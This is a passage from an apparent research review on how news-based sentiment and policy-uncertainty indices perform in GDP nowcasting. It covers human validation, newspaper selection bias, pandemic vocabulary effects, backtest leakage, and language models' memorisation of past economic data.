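The Economic Policy Uncertainty index gave a stronger signal in 2025. Martinez (2025), in *US economic policy uncertainty at record high*, reports that the monthly index reached 715.59 in April, up 413.3% from a year earlier. That was about seven times its 1985–2009 average. McKinsey's *Economic uncertainty hits new high* (2025) reports that the index had already passed its March 2020 high. Davis (2025), in the slides *Destructive Trade Policy*, shows that a related index, which counts articles about trade policy, reached record levels even before the main tariff announcement on 2 April.

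| Episode | Signal from the news | What the economy did |
|---|---|---|
| Euro area, 2019 | Short rise in the estimated recession probability | No recession until the pandemic |
| Euro area, 2022 | Short rise in the estimated recession probability | Growth slowed, but no official recession |
| United States, 2022–23 | Sentiment similar to the early-2000s recession | Weak first half of 2022, then steady growth |
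| United States, April 2025 | Policy uncertainty at a record 715.59 | GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.8% in April–June |

The growth figure for the second quarter of 2025 overstates the economy's strength. Companies rushed to import goods before the tariffs took effect, which reduced measured GDP in the first quarter, and the drop in imports that followed raised it in the second. GDP fell at an annual rate of 0.6% in the first quarter, so annualized growth averaged about 1.6% over the two quarters. That was slower than the year before, but much milder than the spring of 2020, when GDP fell about 8% in a single quarter even though the uncertainty index was lower than in 2025.

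Trade policy was uncertain in April 2025, with tariffs announced, delayed and changed within weeks, and the index is meant to measure that uncertainty. Its reading was a false alarm only for people using it to nowcast GDP. A model estimated on pandemic data would have linked record uncertainty to a collapse in output, and so would have predicted a collapse in 2025 that didn't happen.

### News that is gloomier than the data

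Harris and Sojourner asked whether American economic news had become more negative than the economy justified. They averaged the San Francisco Fed's index over each quarter and standardised it. Using data from 1988 to 2016, they estimated how the index depended on nominal GDP growth, the unemployment rate, consumer price inflation and the change in share prices. News was more positive when growth was fast, unemployment and inflation were low, and share prices were rising.

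Next they used the estimated equation to predict sentiment in years that had played no part in the estimation. The gap is:

gap = actual news sentiment − sentiment predicted from the economic data

The gap averaged −0.11 standard deviations from 1981 to 1987, which is close to zero, and −0.33 from 2017 to September 2023. The difference between the two periods is suggestive but not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.08). Repeating the exercise with three years left out at a time gave small gaps for most periods, but the gap was clearly negative in 2018–20 and about a third larger in 2021–23.

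Their update two months later, *Is the economic news becoming more negative* (Harris and Sojourner, 2024), calculates that inflation would have had to be two percentage points higher throughout 2018–2023, or GDP growth three points lower, for the data to justify the tone of the news. In the last two quarters they measured, the gap had closed and the news was slightly more positive than the equation predicted, but they thought it too soon to say whether the negative bias had ended.

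A gap of this size would matter for a nowcast. In the earlier invented example, one unit of standardised sentiment corresponds to 0.8 points of quarterly growth. A tone that is 0.33 too low would reduce every nowcast by about 0.26 points, or roughly one point at an annual rate. A forecaster could avoid most of this error by using the change in sentiment or by re-estimating the equation often enough to pick up the shift.

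The gap opened before 2020, so the pandemic doesn't explain it. High inflation doesn't explain how it began either, because prices were rising slowly in 2018. The equation was estimated on data from 1988–2016, when inflation was never as high as in 2022. That is a reason for caution, though the equation performed fairly well during the high inflation of 1981.

High prices are a better explanation for the years after 2021. The equation includes inflation, or how fast prices are rising, but not how high they already are. By August 2024, inflation had fallen to 2.6%, but prices were 22% higher than in 2020. *The paradox between the macroeconomy and household sentiment* estimates that the effect of inflation on consumers' mood fades by about half each year, so people remain unhappy long after prices have stopped rising quickly. Newspapers that report this unhappiness would be gloomier than an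 equation with only recent inflation predicts.

The same essay attributes 8.8 points of the shortfall in the Michigan consumer survey to past inflation and 3.6 points to partisanship. Republicans' answers swing about two and a half times as much as Democrats' when the presidency changes hands, so the average falls under a Democratic president. These estimates are for households, and the essay has no equivalent for newspapers. It does cite evidence of a bias in television news, which rarely mentions petrol prices until they pass $3.50 a gallon. That threshold has stayed the same for two decades while other prices rose, so television now starts reporting high petrol prices at a lower real price.

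The San Francisco Fed's switch to a different article database could also explain some of the gap. The original archive ended in April 2015, at about the time the gap appeared. If the bank used the new database only for later articles, the switch alone could have lowered the index.

It is also unclear whether gloomy news made people gloomy or newspapers reflected how their readers already felt. Either way, people kept spending. In March 2023, 46% of Americans polled by Morning Consult said the country was in a recession, but consumer spending rose by 3.8% that quarter, according to Harris and Sojourner.

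## Does an index measure the economy or the tone of the newspapers?

Researchers have no exact measure of an economy's mood, so they compare news-based indices with the judgement of readers, surveys, market prices or GDP. Each comparison tests something different. If a program and human readers both rate an article as gloomy, the program has measured the article's tone correctly, but the article may still be wrong about the economy. If an index moves with a consumer survey, newspapers and households tend to be gloomy at the same time, perhaps for the same reason. Only a comparison with GDP tests whether an index tracks output, which is what a GDP forecaster needs to know.

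### Readers as judges

Shapiro and colleagues drew 800 articles at random from their archive and asked 15 research assistants at the San Francisco Fed to rate them from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). More articles scored below 3 than above it. The rank correlation between the human ratings and the dictionary scores was 0.27 for the general English dictionary, about 0.44 for each of the two specialised ones, and 0.49 for the combined dictionary behind the San Francisco index. A model that used BERT did about as well as the combined dictionary in a test on only 100 articles.

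Mavillonio and colleagues ran a larger experiment on their 2025 articles. They used Prolific, a website for paid research participants, to recruit 444 native English speakers living in Britain or the United States. Each participant rated four articles, and three people rated each of 588 articles. Participants also guessed which rating most other people would give, and earned ten pence for every guess within one point of the consensus. The average of the three ratings served as the benchmark.

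| Test against readers' ratings | FinBERT scores | Dictionary score, San Francisco method | Dictionary score, Barbaglia's word list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | about 0.75 | about 0.70 | about 0.70 |
| Share of variation in ratings explained, all 588 articles | 0.55–0.58 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Share of variation explained, later articles held back for testing | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Sorting into negative, neutral and positive (macro-F1, where 1 is perfect) | 0.67–0.69 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

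Much of the dictionaries' poor result in the last row comes from the cut-offs used to sort articles into three groups. The researchers counted scores above 0.33 as positive, scores below −0.33 as negative and the rest as neutral. These cut-offs suit FinBERT, whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.24 or more. The two dictionary scores have standard deviations of only 0.06 and 0.03, because they average over all the words in an article and most of those words are neutral. An article scored by the San Francisco method would have to be almost five standard deviations above the average to count as positive. With Barbaglia's word list, no article in the full collection scored above 0.25.

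The dictionaries therefore labelled virtually every article neutral. Readers had rated 39% of the articles neutral, so the dictionaries were right 39% of the time. The F1 score for a category combines the share of its labels that are correct with the share of its articles that the method finds. For neutral articles these shares are 0.39 and 1, which gives an F1 of 0.56. The other two categories score zero, so the average of the three is 0.19, the same as a program would get by labelling every article neutral.

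Shapiro and colleagues avoided this problem in their own three-way test. They sorted the articles into negative, neutral and positive groups in the same proportions as the human ratings, so the scale of the scores did not matter.

FinBERT still does better in the tests without a cut-off, but it is unclear by how much. Its lead is small across all 588 articles and large on the articles held back for testing. The accuracy figures are consistent with a test set of only 59 articles, a tenth of the sample. A method normally does worse on articles it hasn't seen, but FinBERT did better on them, which suggests that luck played some part.

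The experiment also used only financial news from a single year without a recession, so it can't show whether either method scores news correctly in a crisis, when accuracy matters most to a forecaster. The readers were members of the public, who may not know whether a steeper yield curve is good news.

### Tone and substance

Both teams told their raters to judge an article's tone rather than its economic substance. Under the San Francisco instructions, an article reporting very high GDP growth could be negative if the journalist worries that the economy is overheating, and one reporting a sharp rise in inflation could be positive if the journalist welcomes it because inflation had been too low.

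This is a sensible way to define sentiment, but a GDP forecaster would want to know about the high growth. A program that matched the readers perfectly would mark that article as bad news and push the nowcast in the wrong direction. Agreement with human readers therefore shows that a score measures the tone of the newspapers, but not whether that tone follows the economy.

Measuring the tone of news accurately does not guarantee a good measure of the economy, as Bisharat and Hean (2026) found with company news in *Evaluating Financial Sentiment in the Age of AI*. They tested 12 scoring methods, from dictionaries to large language models, on 2,264 sentences from financial news that experts had labelled unanimously. The dictionaries labelled 54–64% of the sentences correctly, and the transformer models made for finance over 90%, although some of those models had trained on the same sentences.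 Bisharat and Hean then scored 221 earnings announcements by 15 large American companies. Several methods' scores were related to earnings surprises, the gap between reported profits and analysts' forecasts, but none was significantly related to the next day's share price. The methods that labelled sentences most accurately did not have the strongest links to economic outcomes.

The results are only indirect evidence about GDP nowcasts, because companies, not journalists, write earnings announcements, and next-day share prices are very hard to predict from any data.

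### Auditing the uncertainty index

The Economic Policy Uncertainty index has had the most thorough human check of any news-based index. Baker and colleagues had University of Chicago students read 12,000 articles from American newspapers and decide whether each was about uncertainty over economic policy. The students had a 65-page manual and weekly meetings, and the researchers built a second index from their answers. According to a summary for the Cato Institute, an American think tank, this index and the original computer-generated one had a correlation of 0.86 in quarterly data for 1985–2012 and 0.93 in annual data for 1900–2010.

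These figures are impressive, but the audit was not fully independent of the index, because Baker and colleagues also used it to choose the index's policy words. Keith, O'Connor and colleagues (2020) also point out in *Uncertainty over Uncertainty* that the students labelled only articles that already contained the required words about the economy and uncertainty. An article reporting that it "remains unclear" whether the government will subsidise hiring fits the definition, but it would not have reached the students unless it also contained "uncertain" or "uncertainty". The audit therefore can't show how many such articles the index misses.

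Keith and colleagues also checked how often the students agreed with one another. Only 16% of the articles in the audit data had more than one reader, and those readers agreed 80% of the time. Some agreement would happen by chance. The readers marked about 43% of these articles as being about policy uncertainty, so two people guessing at that rate would agree about 51% of the time (0.43² + 0.57²). The measure that corrects for this is the gain over chance divided by the largest possible gain:

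(0.80 − 0.51) ÷ (1 − 0.51) ≈ 0.6

The students' agreement was moderate. To find out whether careless reading or unclear articles caused the disagreement, Keith and colleagues gave 37 of the articles to ten new readers, a mix of professional analysts and doctoral students. The new readers' labels matched the students' 70% of the time where the students had agreed, and 50% of the time, no better than chance, where they had disagreed. The sample is small and the new readers had much shorter instructions, but the results suggest that some articles are ambiguous, as do the 17 pages of "hard calls" in the original manual.

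If these errors are random, they mostly cancel out in a monthly average. A more serious worry is that another reasonable method might produce a different index. Keith and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 1,844 of the students' labels from 1985–2007 and tested it on 687 articles from 2007–2012. It was right 76% of the time, compared with 70% for the keywords. When they applied both methods to 1.8 million *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007, the two monthly series had a correlation of only 0.38.

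Keith and colleagues call this a concern for the validity of the keyword index, but the classifier may be just as much to blame. It estimated that between 20% and 40% of everything in the *New York Times* was about economic policy uncertainty, which is hard to believe of a newspaper that also covers sport and theatre. Its training articles all mentioned the economy and uncertainty, so they included no ordinary sports reports. It is also unclear which index correlates better with the VIX, a measure of how much investors expect American share prices to swing. The classifier's index had a correlation of 0.26, but the paper gives the figure for the keyword index as 0.15 in one place and 0.37 in another.

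Hartley (2025), in *Narratives to Numbers*, gave language models extra training on the students' audit labels, and the models found nearly twice as many of the articles the students had flagged as keyword methods did. According to the paper, earlier machine-learning versions had narrow subject areas, weak or automatic labels and little validation. But Hartley found that the choice of classifier, cut-off and averaging method substantially changed what the index captured. Researchers using better models therefore still have to decide what counts as uncertainty, and two careful teams may publish different indices under the same name.

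### What a match with consumer confidence shows

Shapiro and colleagues found that their monthly index had a correlation of 0.58 with the Michigan consumer survey from 1980 to 2015, and 0.74 from 2005 onward. Its correlation with the Conference Board's consumer survey was 0.51 over the full period. An index that was only noise, or that relied on a badly flawed dictionary, would not produce correlations this high.

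The match between the news index and the household survey doesn't show that newspapers measure what households think, because both could be responding to the economy. In a recession, journalists write about layoffs and families lose income, so the index and the survey would fall together even if nobody read a newspaper. If people repeat the news to interviewers, the survey isn't an independent check on the index. Boydstun, Highton and Linn (2017) quote a similar warning from earlier researchers. News may predict public opinion only because it captures the economy better than any single official series, without affecting opinion itself.

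A perfect match would also make the index less valuable, since it would only be a faster copy of the survey. The months when the two disagree are more informative. For example, the news index dropped much further than the survey after the September 2001 terrorist attacks and during the Greek debt crisis of July 2011. A likely reason, given by Shapiro, Sudhof and Wilson (2017), is that economic news articles are generally about particular events, while surveys ask about attitudes and expectations. A standoff in Congress can dominate the news for two weeks without changing people's plans to buy a car.

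Shapiro and colleagues also took the part of their index that recent output, consumption, inflation, interest rates and past sentiment didn't explain, and estimated how economic activity changed after it moved. Industrial production and consumer spending rose gradually after an unexpected improvement in news sentiment, peaking 12 to 18 months later. The pattern was similar when they also controlled for the Michigan survey's current value and its previous six months, so the index seems to contain information about the economy that the survey lacks. However, the data end in 2015, and the method can't show whether good news caused the increases or only preceded them.

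The choice of scoring method can matter as much as the choice of survey. Turrell and colleagues compared nine measures of sentiment in British newspapers with five surveys of firms and households. The correlations ranged from 0.1 to 0.7, and a dictionary for texts about financial stability produced the highest. Yet a dictionary of this kind missed the pandemic in the euro area, so past agreement with surveys is weak evidence of how well a word list will work in a crisis with a different vocabulary.

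Uncertainty measures fared worse in Britain. Turrell and colleagues compared five of them, including a version of the Economic Policy Uncertainty index, with measures such as the spread of professional forecasts and the volatility of share prices. Most of the correlations were 0.3 or lower, and those with the volatility of British shares were zero or slightly negative. The correlations alone can't show whether these indices measure a kind of uncertainty that investors ignore or measure very little.

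### Which news newspapers print

An index can mislead even when a program scores every article correctly, because the articles may cover a lopsided selection of events. Sacerdote, Sehgal and Cook (2020) studied such a case in detail in *Why Is All COVID-19 News Bad News?*, using about 23,500 English-language articles and broadcast transcripts from January to July 2020. People classified 200 articles as strongly positive or strongly negative, and a program then learned which phrases were typical of each group and used them to label the rest.

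In major American media, 91% of pandemic stories were negative, against 54% in major outlets elsewhere. Some of that gap probably comes from the program that classified the stories, which learned to treat "White House" as a sign of a negative article. American outlets surely use that phrase more often than Indian or Australian ones. A simple count of negative words doesn't have this problem, and by that measure the American stories were still more negative, by 0.23 standard deviations. The politics of the audience made no difference, and Fox News was about as negative as CNN.

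For a forecaster, the more worrying result is that negativity in the major American outlets was not correlated with the number of new cases. These outlets ran about 15,000 stories that mentioned rising cases and 2,500 that mentioned falling ones. Between 24 April and 27 June, when cases were mostly falling nationally, stories about increases still outnumbered stories about decreases by more than five to one. If newspapers covered job losses and hiring just as unevenly, a news index would fall on time in a recession and then miss the recovery.

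Sacerdote and colleagues suggest that outlets were meeting readers' demand for negative news. The most-read articles in the *New York Times* were far more negative than the average article, and the difference was greatest for articles about COVID-19. The researchers see a parallel with a 2001 study by Niven, which found a strong negative bias in American reporting on unemployment, a subject much closer to what an economic index has to measure.

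Newspapers also choose stories more for their novelty than for the size of their effects. The St. Louis Fed's *Perspectives on U.S. Media Coverage of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021) cites a study of health reporting in the United States in 2003. SARS and bioterrorism killed fewer than a dozen Americans but produced more than 100,000 media reports, while smoking and lack of exercise killed almost 800,000 and received far less attention. Similarly, newspapers report a sudden factory closure but may never report a slow decline in hours worked across thousands of shops, even if the decline reduces GDP more.

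The St. Louis Fed article also raises the question of what counts as too much bad news. Coverage need not be proportional to the number of cases, since a newspaper may have good reasons to emphasise danger. But anyone building an index needs the relationship between events and coverage to stay steady over time.

### Differences between newspapers

Each newspaper also chooses which news to report. *Economy through a lens* covers 462,446 articles about the economy and economic policy published in 13 British newspapers from 1990 to 2016. It scores them separately with a classifier trained on 1,050 hand-labelled articles and with the Loughran–McDonald dictionary. Both methods labelled about 72–74% of test articles correctly.

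The classifier scored tabloids as much gloomier than the quality newspapers, with averages of −0.25 and −0.02 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the dictionary scored the two groups almost the same. The *Sun* was the gloomiest of the 13 newspapers according to the classifier but less gloomy than the *Guardian* according to the dictionary. The gap between tabloids and quality newspapers may therefore be a real difference in tone or a result of how the classifier scores text.

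The San Francisco method removes each newspaper's usual tone with a regression, which works if that tone is constant, but in Britain it wasn't. During the financial crisis, the classifier's average score for the *Daily Mail* dropped by 0.21, while the score for the *Financial Times* barely changed. The two papers also increased their coverage by different amounts, the *Mail* from about 99 economic articles a month to 182 and the *Financial Times* from about 419 to 541.

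An index built from only these two newspapers would fall by about 0.105, halfway between the two changes, if it gave each newspaper equal weight. It would fall by only about 0.05 if it gave each article equal weight, because the *Financial Times* prints three times as many articles. Subtracting each paper's usual tone beforehand doesn't settle which figure is right, because the papers reacted differently to the same crisis.

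Political slant seems to be a smaller problem. Baker and colleagues built separate uncertainty indices from left-leaning and right-leaning American newspapers, and the two moved very similarly. This may not hold for news sentiment, because a newspaper's politics probably affect the tone of its articles more than the number that mention uncertainty.

### Health news in an economic index

The pandemic distorted the indices in a way that no earlier recession had. By the end of March 2020, almost every article in the San Francisco index mentioned the virus and could therefore contain words about illness. A sentiment dictionary gives "severe" the same score whether it describes a recession or a case of pneumonia.

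When an index measures the tone of the newspapers instead of the economy, the error can go in either direction. In an invented example of a score that is too low, a 500-word article reports that a supermarket chain is hiring 5,000 people. It contains eight positive and three negative words, so its score is (8 − 3) / 500 = +0.01. If the reporter adds a few paragraphs about the outbreak, with 12 more negative words such as "deaths" and "infected", and keeps the article at 500 words, the score falls to −0.014. The hiring is the same, but the article now counts as bad economic news.

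The second is a 400-word report about a factory that has closed because many of its workers are ill. It has four positive and ten negative words, so it scores −0.015. If the dictionary lists "positive" as a good word, and the report, at the same length, also says eight times that someone tested positive, the score rises to (12 − 10) / 400 = +0.005 and the factory's closure counts as good news.

Buckman and colleagues did not measure how common either error was, and their comparison of sentiment with coverage of the virus doesn't separate gloom about the economy from gloom about the disease. The San Francisco dictionary took its news vocabulary from articles published up to April 2015, so its score for a word like "hospital" reflects the economic news that mentioned hospitals before then. Sacerdote and colleagues give a measured example of the problem, though not for an economic index. Their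 program learned that "death toll" marks a negative article and "clinical trial" a positive one. Neither phrase describes economic output, but both became common in 2020.

In March and April 2020, words about illness probably helped the San Francisco Fed's news sentiment index track the economy, because deaths and business closures rose together. By the summer the two had diverged, with American cases rising rapidly from mid-June to late July while output was recovering. Health news would have kept the index low through the rebound. The index did stay low, although high unemployment could also explain that.

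Recalculating the index without the sentences about illness would show how much of its negative tone came from them. Methods that score only the words linked to "economy", such as Barbaglia's, should be less affected, because "death toll" rarely describes the economy. FinBERT can use the words around "positive" to interpret it, but it was trained on financial sentences before the pandemic.

### When a biased index can still forecast

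A forecaster can argue that bias in newspaper tone doesn't matter if it is constant, because a nowcasting regression corrects for it automatically. If newspapers are always too gloomy by the same amount, the regression's intercept offsets the error. If sentiment always moves half as much as it should, the estimated slope doubles.

The argument is sound but incomplete, because newspapers that select bad news do more than shift an index by a fixed amount. The table uses invented figures for an economy where 200 companies open or close each month. Newspapers report 90% of closures and 30% of openings, and the score is reported openings minus reported closures, divided by total reports.

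| Economy | Openings and closures | Openings and closures in the papers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boom | 150 and 50 | 45 and 45 | 0 |
| Normal | 100 and 100 | 30 and 90 | −0.5 |
| Slump | 50 and 150 | 15 and 135 | −0.8 |
| Normal, but newspapers report only 10% of openings | 100 and 100 | 10 and 90 | −0.8 |

In the first three rows, the bias is constant and the index still ranks boom, normal times and slump correctly. But the index falls less from normal to slump than from boom to normal, although the economy changes by the same amount. Constant selection of bad news lowers the index even in normal times, so it has less room to fall in a crisis. A straight-line regression would understate the slump, but a forecaster with data on enough past slumps could estimate a curve instead.

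No equation can correct the error in the last row, where the economy is normal but the index has the same value as in a slump because editors have become less interested in good news. A forecaster who had only the index would predict a recession.

The evidence suggests that the bias in newspapers' tone shifts over time. Before 2020 the major American outlets were only slightly more negative than other media, but Sacerdote and colleagues found a much wider gap in stories about COVID-19. British newspapers changed their tone by different amounts in the financial crisis. American economic news has also become gloomier than the official data would predict. In all three cases the bias changed when something unusual happened to the economy or the press, and forecasters rely on news most in unusual times.

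Re-estimating the equation can correct for a slow drift but does little after a sudden change, because a quarterly model needs years of data to estimate a new relationship. Comparing the index with hard data as they arrive is more practical. If the two diverge for several months, the forecaster can give the index less weight.

Keith and colleagues question whether researchers should want to remove the bias. Companies and households don't observe true policy uncertainty any more than economists do. If they hire and spend based on their beliefs, and newspapers shape those beliefs, exaggerated news could have real effects. An index of the newspapers' tone would then measure a cause of the downturn, even if economic conditions didn't justify the gloom. Keith and colleagues suggest testing this by writing artificial articles with more or less policy uncertainty and seeing how readers' economic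 decisions change.

Such an experiment would show whether news can affect decisions, though people in a study risk less than a family deciding whether to buy a house.

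## How can a test on past data mislead?

An index that measures the economy well can still look better in a test on past data than it would have been in use. A common cause is information leakage, which happens when a past forecast uses knowledge that did not exist on the forecast date. A pseudo-real-time test prevents the most obvious kind by removing figures that statisticians had not yet published. Text allows leaks that are harder to spot, because researchers make many choices of words, topics and scales before any forecasting starts.

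### Hindsight in the text

In slides on their British study, Turrell and colleagues list several ways a test on past data can mislead. One is choosing the vocabulary from the whole archive. If a researcher drops the rarest 5% and the most common 5% of words in an archive that runs to 2019, "sub-prime" probably stays in the vocabulary, but the same rule might well have excluded it in 2005.

A topic model estimated on the whole archive contains hindsight too, since some of its topics consist largely of words from a single crisis. Researchers can also introduce hindsight when they choose the words for a dictionary. An indicator that counts "Dodd-Frank", the American banking law of 2010, or "bank stress test" will suit the years around the financial crisis but may be useless in the next crisis.

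Scaling is a less obvious leak. Some methods give a word more weight the rarer it is, often using this formula:

weight = log (all articles ÷ articles that contain the word)

Suppose "lockdown" appears in 10 of the 100,000 articles printed through 2019 and in 20,000 of the 25,000 printed in 2020. In January 2020 its weight would have been log 10,000, or 9.2. The weight calculated from the whole archive is 1.8. In this case the leak makes the index look worse, because it removes most of the weight from the word that mattered most in 2020.

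Standardising an index using data from after the forecast date can change the forecasts of a ridge regression, because ridge regression shrinks coefficients by an amount that depends on the scale of the inputs. It does not change the forecasts of an ordinary regression.

Turrell and colleagues also warn against estimating a model only once, on early years, and testing it on later ones, because this doesn't show how hard it is to keep topics comparable when a central bank re-estimates its model.

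### What re-estimation did in the Dutch study

Van Dijk and de Winter re-estimated their topic model every month, so the word "corona" could not shape a topic before the newspaper used it. They also measured how re-estimation affected accuracy by comparing the re-estimated model with an ordinary topic model that had 16 fixed topics. The table shows the RMSFE relative to the fixed-topic model, first with monthly re-estimation alone and then with a layered structure of broad and narrow topics added.

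| Estimate for a second quarter made on | Re-estimated monthly | Re-estimated monthly, with layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 1 May | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 1 June | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| 1 July | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 1 August | 1.00 | 1.02 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, and van Dijk and de Winter conclude that re-estimation helps more with interpreting the topics than with forecasting. The result is reassuring, but it doesn't show that leakage is harmless, because the table shows only the net effect of two opposing changes. Re-estimation removes the unfair advantage from leakage, which should raise the error, and lets topics adapt to new vocabulary, which should lower it.

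The test still used some later information, because the vocabulary of 2,135 nouns comes from the whole archive. The model for 2003 therefore already included the word "Covid". Van Dijk and de Winter argue that this causes no problems, because a word that doesn't appear in a 15-year window gets almost no weight. That seems right for new words, but the vocabulary may wrongly exclude some old ones. A word had to appear in at least 0.1% of all articles from 1985 to 2021, so a term that was common for only a year or two in the 1990s could be left out.

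The researchers also used revised official figures instead of the first releases that forecasters had at the time. In a British test of this kind, a nowcast for May 2020 would use the ONS's later, larger estimate of the fall in output in March. This favours the benchmark, so the test probably understates the gain from text.

### Three quarters out of 69

Even a test with no leakage can mislead if a few quarters decide the result. In the Dutch study, the nowcast made in the second month of the quarter had an RMSFE of 1.47 without text. Leaving out the first quarter of 2009 and the second and third quarters of 2020 reduced it to 0.56. Squaring each figure and multiplying by the number of quarters gives the total squared error:

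- all 69 quarters: 69 × 1.47² ≈ 149
- the 66 ordinary quarters: 66 × 0.56² ≈ 21
- the three crisis quarters: 149 − 21 = 128, or 86% of the total

4% of the quarters account for 86% of the squared error. The share is 89% for the nowcast a month earlier and still 56% for the last backcast, two weeks before the official figure.

If a news index reduced every error in the 66 ordinary quarters by 10%, the overall RMSFE would fall by only about 1%. If it instead reduced only the three crisis errors by 10%, the RMSFE would fall by about 9%. A central bank that uses its model every month might prefer the first index, even though the second would score much better on the usual measure.

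Any claim that text helps in crises therefore rests on very little evidence. The three Dutch quarters come from only two episodes, and when van Dijk and de Winter revised their model, the gain in crises disappeared, even though the articles and quarters were the same. The British gain comes mostly from 2008–09. Each study can show that its index helped in a particular crisis, but showing that text helps in crises generally would take many more crises than any one country's newspaper archive covers. Adding countries gives limited help because most of them went through the same two crises.

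Researchers decide which quarters count as a crisis after seeing the GDP figures. A forecaster who wanted to use text only in a crisis would have to recognise the crisis while it was happening, which is what the index is meant to help with.

The Diebold–Mariano test is a poor guide when text helps in only a few crisis quarters. Suppose text makes no difference in 66 quarters and reduces the squared error by the same amount in each of the other three. The average gain and its standard error are then both proportional to that amount, so the statistic is about 1.8 whether text removes a tenth of the error in the crisis quarters or all of it. That is below the usual threshold of 1.96, although it would pass the looser one-sided test that van Dijk and de Winter use. If text helps in only one quarter, the statistic is 1.0, so even a perfect nowcast of the worst quarter on record would not make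 the gain significant. If text helps in two quarters and does equal harm in the third, the statistic is below 0.6.

### Trying many versions

Most teams try several versions of an index before they publish one. Van Dijk and de Winter tried windows of 5, 10 and 15 years for the topic model, several ways of averaging word scores, and moving averages of different lengths. They chose the scoring rule that best fitted annual GDP growth, and a six-month average because it matched the turning points of the business cycle well. Their reasons are sensible and disclosed, but the GDP figures that guided these choices include the ones used in the test. The index's correlation of 0.79 with annual GDP growth is probably a little higher as a result.

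Suppose a team tries 20 versions of an index that has no forecasting value, and chance alone gives their relative RMSFEs a standard deviation of 0.05 around 1. If the versions are independent, the best of them will have a relative RMSFE of about 0.91 on average, an apparent gain of 9%. The best of five would show a gain of about 6%. Versions of one index usually resemble each other, which makes these gains smaller. But under the Dutch rule of thumb, a gain of 5% is economically important, and trying a modest number of versions could produce that by chance.

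Turrell and colleagues searched more widely than most, with 14 simple measures and six machine-learning methods, each of which they could test on nine targets, three newspapers and three horizons. That makes up to 1,620 comparisons with each benchmark, of which about 80 would be significant at the 5% level by chance even if text did not improve forecasts. Their presentation shows results for all the measures, including the many that added nothing to the factor model. Readers can therefore see that the neural network's gains are not a few lucky cases, which the best result for the *Daily Mail* alone would not have shown.

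Null results like these get less attention. Nobody knows how many failed tests of news text go unpublished, and even in published papers the failures are harder to find. The abstract of the 2023 Dutch paper reports that newspaper sentiment made nowcasts more accurate, especially in crises, but doesn't mention that the version with 64 topics usually did worse than using no text. Anyone who read only the abstracts in this literature would probably overestimate how often text helps.

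The standard remedy is to make every choice on early data and then test once on later data. But there have been so few crises that holding one back for the test leaves little evidence for making those choices. A team that held back the pandemic would have had to choose a dictionary using 2008–09 alone, and in the euro area it would have chosen the wrong one.

### Language models already know what happened

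Language models add another source of leakage. A model trained after 2020 has processed a lot of text about the pandemic recession, so if a researcher gives it articles from March 2020 and asks for a nowcast of second-quarter GDP, it may reproduce the official figure from its training data.

Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, measured how much a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o had memorised. The model's training data end in October 2023. They asked it for economic figures, giving only the name and date of each. For GDP growth and inflation, they asked for the first published estimate. The table shows the average size of the error in percentage points.

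| Figure | January 1990 to September 2023 | October 2023 to February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| Inflation | 0.04 | 0.38 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| Ten-year government bond yield | 0.06 | 0.48 |

The later period has only six GDP figures, but the errors rise sharply for every series. An average error of 0.15 points for GDP growth, with no data supplied, would be extraordinary in a forecast but is unremarkable in a memory test.

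The model could also work out the date of news from its headlines. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave it about nine front-page headlines from a single day's *Wall Street Journal*, without the date. For days before the end of its training data, it named the right year 98% of the time, the right month 90% of the time and the exact day 47% of the time. For later days, it got the year right only 29% of the time. So removing the date from an article doesn't stop a model from linking it to what happened next.

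Researchers who use a language model only to score articles face a milder version of the problem. Lopez-Lira and colleagues give the example of a 2007 article about housing, which a model trained only on text up to 2007 might label optimistic and a model trained on accounts of the 2008 crash might label negative. An index built with the second model would fall before the crisis, making it look as if newspapers had given a warning when they had not. Lopez-Lira and colleagues don't measure how large this effect is for news sentiment. A short report from early January 2020 about pneumonia cases in Wuhan would be an obvious place to look for it.

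A test on past data can overstate an index's accuracy if the language model behind it was trained on text about the period being tested. FinBERT came out in 2019, so its training text can't cover the pandemic, although it may cover the 2008 financial crisis. ChatGPT's training text does cover the pandemic, so a test of a ChatGPT index on 2020 can have this problem.

Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) found in *Total Recall?* that a language model's memory of past data can distort a test even when that memory is imprecise. They asked Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet for quarterly US figures going back to the 1940s and averaged ten answers to each question. It recalled unemployment and inflation closely but missed many of the quarterly swings in GDP. Their estimates of recall are lower than those for GPT-4o, and they suggest that the model or the prompt may explain the difference.

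When Crane and colleagues asked a model for the revised GDP figure, its answers behaved like a weighted average, with about 59% of the weight on the revised figure and 41% on the first estimate. When they asked for the first estimate, the revised figure still got about 34% of the weight. A model asked to act as a forecaster in the past may therefore use revisions that came out years later. The tested model's answers about publication dates were also unreliable, so for a typical past date it was likely to treat some unpublished figure as already available.

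There is weaker evidence that news from the next quarter affects the model's memory of the current one. Crane and colleagues told the model to use no information from after the quarter it was estimating. In data since 1990, its estimate was still about 0.16 points higher when growth in the following quarter was one percentage point above professional forecasters' expectations. The link appears only when they control for other GDP data, and they call the evidence preliminary.

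### Trying to make a model forget

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ignore what happened later. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and predict whether quarterly GDP growth would exceed 2.5%. It was right 97.6% of the time before 2010 and 98.0% of the time after it, but only 40% of the time for quarters after its training data ended. Crane and colleagues found something similar with Claude, whose errors rose only modestly when they told it to forecast as if the quarter had not yet happened.

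Lopez-Lira and colleagues also prove that no instruction to the model can fix such a test. A correct answer may come from forecasting well or from remembering the outcome, and a wrong one may come from forecasting badly or from imitating what a forecaster of the time would have thought. The researcher sees only the answer, so the test can't measure forecasting skill.

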